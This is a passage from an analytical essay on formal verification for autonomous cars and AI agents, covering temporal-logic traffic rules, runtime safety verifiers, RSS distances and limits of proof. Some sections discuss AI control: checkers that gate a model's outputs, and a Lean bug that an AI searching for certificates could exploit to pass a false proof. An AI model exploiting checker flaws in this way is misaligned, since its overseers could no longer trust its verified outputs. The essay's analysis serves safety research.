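Because the weights are powers of two, a collision adds more to the total than breaking one rule at each of the three lower weights, which adds 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The total doesn't reflect how badly the car broke a rule, so a scrape and a head-on crash score the same.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. That logic handles the order of events but has no convenient way to express durations. For rules with time limits, *TR2MTL* (2024) recommends metric or signal temporal logic, which attach a time interval to each operator:

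F₍₀,₃₎ φ: φ holds at some moment in the next three seconds

G₍₀,₃₎ φ: φ holds throughout the next three seconds

Suppose a driver whom another car has just cut off gets three seconds to restore a safe gap *d*. The norm is

G(cut-in → F₍₀,₃₎ gap ≥ d)

Signal temporal logic can also measure the size of a violation. If *d* is 79 metres and the gap never exceeds 70 metres in those three seconds, the car falls short by 9 metres. A planner that can't avoid breaking the rule can at least look for the plan with the smallest shortfall.

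A computer can evaluate this formula on a recorded drive from the cars' positions alone. To apply it before acting, the car has to predict the gap for the next three seconds, which depends partly on what the driver in front does.

Experts have formalised only selected traffic rules by hand, such as those for intersections and overtaking. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, use a language model to speed up this work. Their system links each legal provision to the road features it concerns, such as a T-junction or a work zone. It then finds the provisions that apply to a scene and derives from them what the car must and must not do.

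Finding the right provisions was difficult. On 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law, a small language model without extra training found 96% of the relevant features, but only 19% of the features it named were relevant. For example, it often linked rules that only mentioned traffic lights to intersections. After Jian and colleagues trained a short prompt for each feature, 76% of the named features were relevant, and the model still found 95% of the relevant ones. Their system also derived more accurate requirements than the alternatives they tried. However, they measured accuracy by how closely the text resembled a hand-written reference, so a requirement that wrongly left out the word "not" could still score well.

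The benchmark *TrafficSignBench* (September 2026) still describes compliance with traffic rules as largely unexplored in evaluations of automated driving. Planners usually learn the rules implicitly from recordings of expert drivers, which contain few of the unusual situations where a particular rule matters. The benchmark adds automatic rule checkers and simulated situations in which the car must deliberately choose to comply.

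### Every lawful position of the other cars

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich verifies each movement just before the car makes it. Checking every traffic situation in advance would be hopeless, since by the group's estimate there are at least 10⁸² of them. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a cycle that the car repeats whenever it plans:

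1. The car predicts every position that each nearby road user could lawfully reach in the next few seconds, allowing for errors in its measurements. It assumes, for example, that other vehicles won't reverse in their lane or move into a lane for oncoming traffic.
2. It takes the first part of its planned movement and adds a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving onto the hard shoulder.
3. It calculates the space it might itself occupy, allowing for imperfect steering and braking, and checks that this space never overlaps with the predicted positions.
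4. If the check succeeds, the car drives the first part of the plan and starts again. If it can't find a new verified plan, it carries out the previous fail-safe manoeuvre.

With O(t) for the space that a road user might occupy at time *t*, the third step requires

O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every t up to the end of the manoeuvre

The old manoeuvre is still safe in step 4 because its check already covered everything other road users could lawfully do. It also ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place, so checking a few seconds ahead is enough, as with other backup controllers. The whole calculation took 16 milliseconds in a simulated motorway scene and 14 milliseconds in a simulated town scene.

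The car's stopping place needs to be chosen carefully. Jian and colleagues mention a driverless Waymo taxi that reportedly stopped illegally and hindered emergency crews. A backup that always stopped the car wherever it happened to be could cause the same problem.

The predicted sets are a sound over-approximation of lawful traffic, and they grow quickly as the car predicts further ahead. A gentle fail-safe manoeuvre takes longer than a hard one, so the car must predict further ahead and is more likely to reject its plan. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and avoiding excessive caution.

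The planner doesn't need to be verified, because the safety layer checks whatever it proposes. *SanDRA* (2025) uses this to let a language model make driving decisions. It checks for collisions against every movement in the predicted sets, but checks some traffic rules only against each vehicle's most likely movement. It therefore provides weaker assurance that the car will obey those rules than that it will avoid collisions.

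### Test drives and recorded traffic in Munich

Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* reports 127 driving experiments with a BMW at speeds of up to 15 m/s (54 km/h). For safety, the other road users were foam dummies and simulated vehicles. In one experiment, the car used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds, swerved from side to side and ignored a dummy car ahead. The verifier let the planner drive for seven seconds, until the last moment at which the car could still stop safely, and then braked. The car avoided a collision in all 127 experiments.

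These tests couldn't show how often the verifier would intervene in ordinary traffic, so Pek and Althoff had a human drive four times along a 17-kilometre route between Munich and a nearby town, then ran the verifier on the recordings. It treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as the plan. On the drive with the most interventions, it approved 6,056 of 6,157 plans (98.36%). Pek and Althoff examined the other 101 by hand.

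| Reason for rejecting the plan | Cases | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| The car's information about its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road | 3 | yes |
| The model had no right-of-way rules | 33 | no |
| The solver missed a manoeuvre that existed | 14 | no |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | no |

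The verifier would have been in control for roughly 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. This is useful evidence against the worry that a provably safe filter would hardly let a car drive. The results don't show how many accidents the verifier would prevent, because it never controlled the car on these drives and they covered only one route.

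*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on recordings of critical urban situations. The simulated car made only safe movements, even with a planner that did not account for other traffic. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports that people in user studies of an adaptive cruise control felt significantly safer and more comfortable with the safety layer.

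### Deriving a safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) replaces most of this prediction with a few formulas. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS interprets the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, as a small number of rules, such as not hitting the car in front.

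Suppose the front car is travelling at speed v_f and brakes at no more than b_f. It travels another

v_f² / 2b_f

before it stops. The rear car is travelling at v_r and needs a response time ρ. In the worst case, it accelerates at *a* throughout that time, which takes it

v_r ρ + ½aρ²

further and raises its speed to v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_r or more, so its braking distance is at most

(v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r

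The model assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear car is sure to. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is therefore the slower one until both have stopped. So the gap is smallest either at the beginning or at the end, and the rear car is safe if the initial gap exceeds the difference between the two stopping distances:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

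If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of at most 2 m/s², rear braking of at least 4 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s². Then

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.125 − 56.25 ≈ 79 metres

The rest of the proof is an induction. When the gap shrinks to *d*, the rear car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula already allows for this, so the cars don't collide, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formally verified versions for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

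The proof assumes that the front car won't brake harder than 8 m/s². The table shows how the required gap changes with that limit.

| Hardest braking by the front car | Required gap | Gap in seconds at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m | 3.0 |
| no limit | 135 m | 4.5 |

If the real front car can brake at 10 m/s², a rear car following at 80 metres obeys the verified rule, but the gap is about 10 metres too short. In the worst case the rule allows, the rear car hits the front car at about 9 m/s (33 km/h). The proof is still valid, but its assumption about how hard the front car can brake is false.

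A crash isn't certain even then, because the rear car may brake harder than its guaranteed minimum. If it brakes at 8 m/s², a gap of about 30 metres is enough.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. Assuming no limit would be safest, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which would disrupt normal traffic. The researchers want regulators to set such values, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another. "Keep at least *d* metres away" is a state norm that a car can check from its sensors, and *d* is based on a prediction about other drivers, much as the airline's 90-minute rule was based on one about transfers.

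### What the assumption of lawful behaviour buys

RSS and the Munich method aim to guarantee only that the automated car won't cause an accident. No method can guarantee that a car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

Assuming that others obey the law helps a great deal for that purpose, because the car then doesn't have to model what other drivers want or notice. The traffic code limits what they may do, so the predicted sets stay small enough to leave the car room to drive. If there is a collision, investigators can show that somebody else broke a rule.

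The assumption also helps with a problem with simulators. Suppose engineers have confirmed that a simulator predicts the accident rate of their current software almost perfectly, and then install new software that very rarely confuses human drivers with an odd movement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the simulator may not include this confusion, because the old software never caused it. The set of all lawful movements doesn't depend on how likely each reaction is, so it still covers confused drivers as long as they stay within the law.

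Traffic law thus appears in both the specification and the world model. If engineers leave a right-of-way rule out of the specification, their car may fail to give way. Without that rule in the world model, the car predicts that others will pull out in front of it and becomes too cautious, as happened 33 times in the Munich recordings. In a world model, the dangerous mistake is including a rule that people don't follow.

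When a road user breaks a traffic rule, Pek and colleagues stop assuming that this road user will follow it. For example, once a vehicle drives the wrong way, they enlarge its predicted set. This works if the car detects the violation in time to avoid a collision, but the first sign may be the swerve that causes the crash. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules. Their own method adapts to misbehaviour but has a milder form of the same weakness.

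Such a proof is easy to overstate. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a blog post that defends provable safety for this narrow task, originally stated that if everyone follows the rules, cars will only "have" accidents when their sensors are wrong. A reader objected that the road might be slippery, that the software might misread the road's layout, and that real pedestrians don't follow RSS. The author changed "have" to "cause" and argued that a responsible car need not be able to avoid every pedestrian who jumps out from behind an obstacle.

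### Sensors and changing conditions

Both methods also need the car to perceive what is around it. Pek and Althoff assume that it detects every obstacle as soon as the obstacle comes into view. The predicted set still contains a cyclist whose speed the car misjudges within known limits, but the car computes no set for a cyclist it fails to detect. Dietterich raised a related problem in a comment on the blog post. A car will meet toddlers, deer, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport, whose movements are hard to predict even when the car sees them.

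Redundant sensors reduce the risk of missing something. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two detection systems fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². If each had a one in 100,000 chance of missing a vehicle in an hour, the chance of both doing so in the same hour would be one in ten billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly use redundancy to argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could support a target of one fatality per billion hours. Proving that rate by test driving would take about 30 billion miles. However, the calculation depends on the sensors failing independently, and heavy rain can impair several at once.

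A car therefore has to monitor whether the conditions behind its safety argument still hold. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that the car must work out what poor visibility or low sensor confidence means for safe driving, not just detect it. The distance formula does this for some assumptions. If a monitor finds that the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², the required gap rises from 79 to 119 metres, and the car can drop back. Zou's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how reliably cars detect such changes.

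Other assumptions are much harder to monitor. The rear car can measure the front car's braking only once the front car brakes, and by then the gap may already be too short.

### Cars without crash guarantees

Dickson uses automated driving as evidence against GS AI. The industry has invested heavily, lives are at risk, and a proof that a car can't crash would be extremely valuable. Yet, as *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out, no car ships with such a proof. Dickson concludes that the best we can expect is guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

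The observation is strong evidence against promises to guarantee physical outcomes. If no one has produced such a guarantee for driving, which has written rules and well-understood mechanics, we should doubt claims that one is close for AI systems in less orderly settings.

But no amount of progress in verification could produce a car that nobody can hit, so the absence of that guarantee is weak evidence against conditional guarantees. The absence of a certified product doesn't show that the method fails, either. Pek and Althoff say that authorities must regulate the safety of automated vehicles before manufacturers can certify their technique for series production.

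Dickson's conclusion also describes the Munich verifier quite accurately. The verifier uses a simplified model of traffic and looks about five seconds ahead. These short guarantees join up to cover a whole journey, but only while the car detects the other road users and they drive as the model allows.

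## What automated proof makes cheaper and what it leaves undone

The Munich verifier can check a manoeuvre in milliseconds, partly because it looks only a few seconds ahead. An AI agent that repairs a large program may take hundreds of actions, and a proof about all of them could require far more work. How much of that work AI can do depends on whether the work is finding the proof, checking it, or describing the system the proof is about.

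### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker reads the list once, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. Finding a proof requires choosing each step. With ten plausible choices each time, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, and most of them don't reach the statement being proved.

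Some claims have certificates that are much shorter than a step-by-step account of what the system does. Suppose that *x* is the load on a power line, as a percentage of what the line can carry, and that a controller keeps the next minute's load to at most 0.5x + 40. To prove that the load never exceeds 100, it is enough to find a limit *c*, no higher than 100, such that the load starts at or below *c* and

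x ≤ c ⇒ 0.5x + 40 ≤ c

A limit of 90 works because any load up to 90 leads to at most 85, whereas a limit of 70 fails because a load of 70 can lead to 75. If a line starts at or below 90, that limit is a certificate that its load will stay at or below 90 in every later minute, and it can be checked with one short calculation.

For a system with many variables, the certificate is a function instead of a number, and finding one by hand can be practically impossible. Ammann's programme thesis for ARIA therefore proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates. As in the gatekeeper design, AI would search for the certificate and a small, trusted program would check it.

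Even when a proof checker is small, a bug in the code around it can let a false proof through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the proof assistant Lean could accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text string. If the requested part started at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

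The fault lay outside Lean's kernel, the core that checks each proof step. The false proof depended on trusting compiled code, an extra assumption that Lean lists on request. In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple argued that AI systems would find a trusted kernel much harder to game than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is plausible as long as the operator rejects proofs with extra assumptions. Otherwise, an AI that searches hard for certificates the checker will accept may find a flaw like this one. Trail of Bits came across it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

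### Why long plans are hard to model-check

A model checker has to account for every state the system can reach. Suppose an airline agent must check the flight status of each booking before cancelling it. The state has to record which bookings the agent has already checked, so *n* bookings give 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a billion for 30 bookings. Longer plans usually involve more items, and a larger vocabulary adds more facts about each item. Every extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.

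The standard method for temporal formulas takes time roughly proportional to

|M| · 2^|φ|

where |M| is the number of states in the model and |φ| is the length of the formula. Most norms are short, so the number of states is usually the problem. Several agents working at once make it worse, since two agents with 1,000 states each have a million joint states.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies model-checked the long tasks that agents now attempt, such as the software repairs in the SWE-bench benchmark, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions.

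Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in late May 2026 for English-language work published since 2022 on planning agents built on language models. One reviewer screened 71 records and kept 38, which don't include Soteria. Only four of the 38 use model checking, including the work by Ramani and colleagues with GPT-5, so the finding about long tasks rests on few studies.

In September, three of the authors tested their selection by screening the 37 records that a repeated search returned. All three accepted 11 records that the survey didn't include, ten of which had been available in May, and rejected three that it did include. The survey is therefore weak evidence that nobody has model-checked a long agent task. The growth in the number of states is a better reason to expect such work to be rare.

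Length alone doesn't make a plan hard to verify. The tool AgentProof checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Developers write these graphs in advance, and the tool mostly checks the order of steps rather than data such as booking details. Of 18 workflows it checked, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a rule requiring human approval. AgentProof can't check a plan in advance if the agent makes it up as it goes along.

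Other verifiers limit the growth in computation by describing many states with one formula, or by reusing proofs of parts, as Soteria does with its sub-plans. A runtime monitor checks only the run that happens, so it avoids most of this computation but can't detect whether the next permitted action leads to a dead end.

### Proofs that used to take years

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to find proofs. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where teams of AI agents have translated long published proofs into code that a computer can check.

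| Mathematics | Who formalised it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem | 15 people | six years |
| Feit–Thompson theorem and three further theorems | an AI workflow called FormaTheoria | about seven months |
| Classification of finite simple groups, which includes Feit–Thompson | dozens of AI agents, directed by staff at Axiom | 24 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens of AI agents, largely on their own | 11 days |

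The figures for Feit–Thompson come from Han Yangmei's 2026 report in *China Science Daily*. The classification of finite simple groups identifies the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the computer-checked version has 43.1 million lines.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected formalising it to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, AI agents produced 13 million lines and about six billion tokens of output. They failed at first because they lost track of the project. They succeeded on a platform that maps the theorem statements and stores each one separately from its proof, which let them work in parallel and reuse one another's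 results.

Proofs about software now take less work too. Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro, a 2026 system, produced correct proofs for 86% of DafnyBench, a benchmark for the verifier that Soteria uses. The previous best was 16 percentage points lower. Another system, AutoRocq, attempted 641 theorems from a software-verification competition without first training on example proofs. The survey rates the certainty of the 86% figure as very low because it comes from one study on one benchmark. Anthropic's proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries are better evidence that such methods work on software people use.

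For Fermat's Last Theorem, people had very little left to check. According to Anthropic's technical account, they wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents wrote and checked all the other statements. Software then confirmed that the goal, which mentions only whole numbers and basic arithmetic, matched the version in Lean's main community library. Even if an agent defined some intermediate notion strangely, that can't make a false theorem pass, because Lean still has to derive the goal from its axioms.

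A theorem about an AI agent includes the world model in its statement. If a tool contract omits an effect, such as the loss of the return flight, a faster prover will verify the faulty plan sooner but won't detect the omission. The omission may even make the proof easier, because there is one fewer possible failure to rule out.

### Dickson's prediction about modelling

In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help with proving but saw little evidence that it would soon transform modelling and specification, which must come before any proof. Physicists and biologists have already spent millions of hours on models that remain far from complete. Dickson therefore doubted that even many AI systems as capable as human experts would make a decisive difference. If building the models required superintelligent AI, the help would come too late.

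Ammann, of ARIA's programme, also expects trust to still depend on specifications and assumptions when proofs are automated. Unlike Dickson, Ammann expects AI to help with these soon, but the programme thesis reports no measured gain in the speed or accuracy of modelling.

Older tests of language models support Dickson's view. The survey describes a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated planning problems into the formal language PDDL. Its output was syntactically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models with better tools have done better on related tasks, such as hard tax calculations.

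Recent work in mathematics is stronger evidence against the prediction, because the agents had to formalise definitions as well as proofs. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes translating an entire 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into a reusable library. Han reports that FormaTheoria resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and took a different route to avoid it.

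Mathematics offers a test of definitions that most world models lack. If an agent gets an important definition wrong, later theorems often become impossible to prove, and the agent has to go back and revise it. If a model of an airline leaves out fog, the proofs still go through, and the error shows up only when fog delays flights and passengers miss their connections.

Dickson's argument about expert labour works better for some kinds of modelling than for others. Formalising mathematics used to be limited by expert labour too, and adding dozens of capable agents did transform it. Models of the human body are also limited by missing measurements, which agents can't obtain by thinking for longer. The missing facts about software tools are much easier to get, because agents could run the tests on a copy of the database themselves. We should therefore expect AI to speed up modelling for norm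 checkers and cybersecurity well before it does so for biology. However, nobody in this debate has yet produced a modelling result comparable to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Model weights that are too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The parameters are also floating-point numbers, which computers round during calculations. In standard double precision, for example, the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 depends slightly on the order of addition. A proof that treats the parameters as exact real numbers may therefore be wrong about the program that actually runs.

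This is a serious objection to any attempt to prove that a language model *N* gives an acceptable output for every input *x*:

for every x: P(N(x))

Norm checkers and the gatekeeper version of GS AI can avoid it by checking each output before it takes effect. Let *C* be the checker and *r* a refusal or other fallback. The combined system is

F(x) = N(x) if C approves N(x), and r otherwise

If *C* approves only outputs that satisfy *P*, and *r* also satisfies *P*, then F(x) satisfies *P* for every input. The proof doesn't depend on the weights of *N*, so it still holds if somebody replaces *N* with a larger model. In Soteria, the output is a plan with a few states or a single tool call. The Munich verifier used the same method to keep a car safe even when the planner chose speeds at random.

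The checker has to cover every output that matters. Soteria's monitor checks tool calls, so an agent could still mislead a passenger in a chat message. The fallback must also be acceptable, and refusing to act may not be if a passenger's flight has been cancelled.

The objection also applies when GS AI is used to certify a neural network that will run without a check on each output, such as a power grid controller. Ammann accepts that a direct proof about such a network may be infeasible, which is one reason she is interested in learned certificates. A grid controller can be much smaller than a language model, but someone still has to prove that the certificate's conditions hold for everything the network might do.

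### Impossibility results and checkers that can refuse

Several recent papers argue that full verification of AI is impossible or intractable in principle. How much this matters for norm checking and GS AI depends on what happens when the checker can't find a proof. Both can refuse the plan, so neither needs a checker that recognises every acceptable plan.

**Safe, trusted AGI.** Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of these properties:

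- It is safe, meaning that it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted, meaning that people assume it is safe.
- It is an AGI, meaning that it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof constructs a program that gets the system's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. In an airline version, a plan might submit itself to the verifier. If the verifier approves, the plan cancels a booking without checking the flight status. Otherwise, it transfers the customer to a human. A sound verifier can't approve this plan, because the plan would then break a rule. Without approval, the plan breaks no rule, so a person who trusts the verifier can prove that the plan is acceptable.

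The theorem depends on self-reference and on a demanding definition of AGI, under which one unsolved instance disqualifies a system. Adding the missing proof to the system doesn't help, because one can build a new program around the improved version. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a graph. The graph problem is finite, but the system must run for almost as many steps as the size of the graph, even though a person can give a short proof.

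A checker that refuses unproved plans is still safe, since the definition of safety explicitly allows "don't know", but it will sometimes refuse a good plan. An airline can avoid the particular plan above by not giving its agent access to the verifier as a tool.

**Complexity of the instance.** Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, combines an input, an output and a policy into one string *x*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, so a random string has high complexity and a repetitive one has low complexity. Let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for any sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list, and for every large enough *n*, the system can't prove any statement of the form

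P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

Suppose a formal system could prove that no program shorter than *n* bits produces a particular output *x*. A short program could search the system's proofs for such a statement, then print the *x* in it. The program would need to contain only the system's rules and the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits to write down. For large *n*, the program would be shorter than *n* bits, contradicting the claim that no program that short produces *x*.

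Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only that a case complies, P(x), while the contradiction comes entirely from proving that its complexity exceeds a bound, K(x) > n. For example, suppose a booking may use at most three gift cards. A customer can paste in a long random message, making the case arbitrarily complex, but a checker can still count the gift cards. Hasan also assumes that a large share of possible strings comply with the policy, which ensures that complex compliant cases exist but doesn't make them hard to certify.

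No verifier can be complete for rules about what an arbitrary program will eventually do, because such rules are undecidable, not because the individual case is complex. As a solution, Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output. This sensibly divides the work between a prover and a checker, and it fits both norm checking and GS AI. But it wouldn't overcome the claimed limit, because a formal system that can't prove P(x) has no proof to attach.

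*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) considers an AI system that has to interpret ambiguous terms in its own rules. "Helpful" might mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests, and "honest" might mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. Some combinations conflict. With *n* ambiguous terms and two meanings for each, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the system must determine whether any of them satisfies all the constraints.

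Young proves that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The result depends on allowing any number of terms and any pattern of constraints. Young suggests that a system that answers too quickly can't have verified its interpretation completely, but this holds only for hard cases. For example, a computer can quickly test all of the combinations for twenty ambiguous terms, which number about a million.

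A norm checker usually doesn't need to search for an interpretation, because people choose one when they write the formulas. If an AI system proposes the interpretation instead, a program can check it against the constraints, and the operator can refuse to proceed if the search takes too long. Passing this check would show only that the interpretation is consistent. Both readings of Ryanair's refund rule are consistent, so a solver can't determine which one the airline meant.

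In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young uses information theory to argue more broadly that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Young also proposes physical safety limits that work whatever state the software is in. The argument depends on the concept meaning more than any formula captures, so it matters much more for a GS AI system that must prevent harm in general than for a checker that enforces an airline's written rules. Refusing unproved plans offers no protection here, because a harmful plan can be validly proved to satisfy the incomplete definition.
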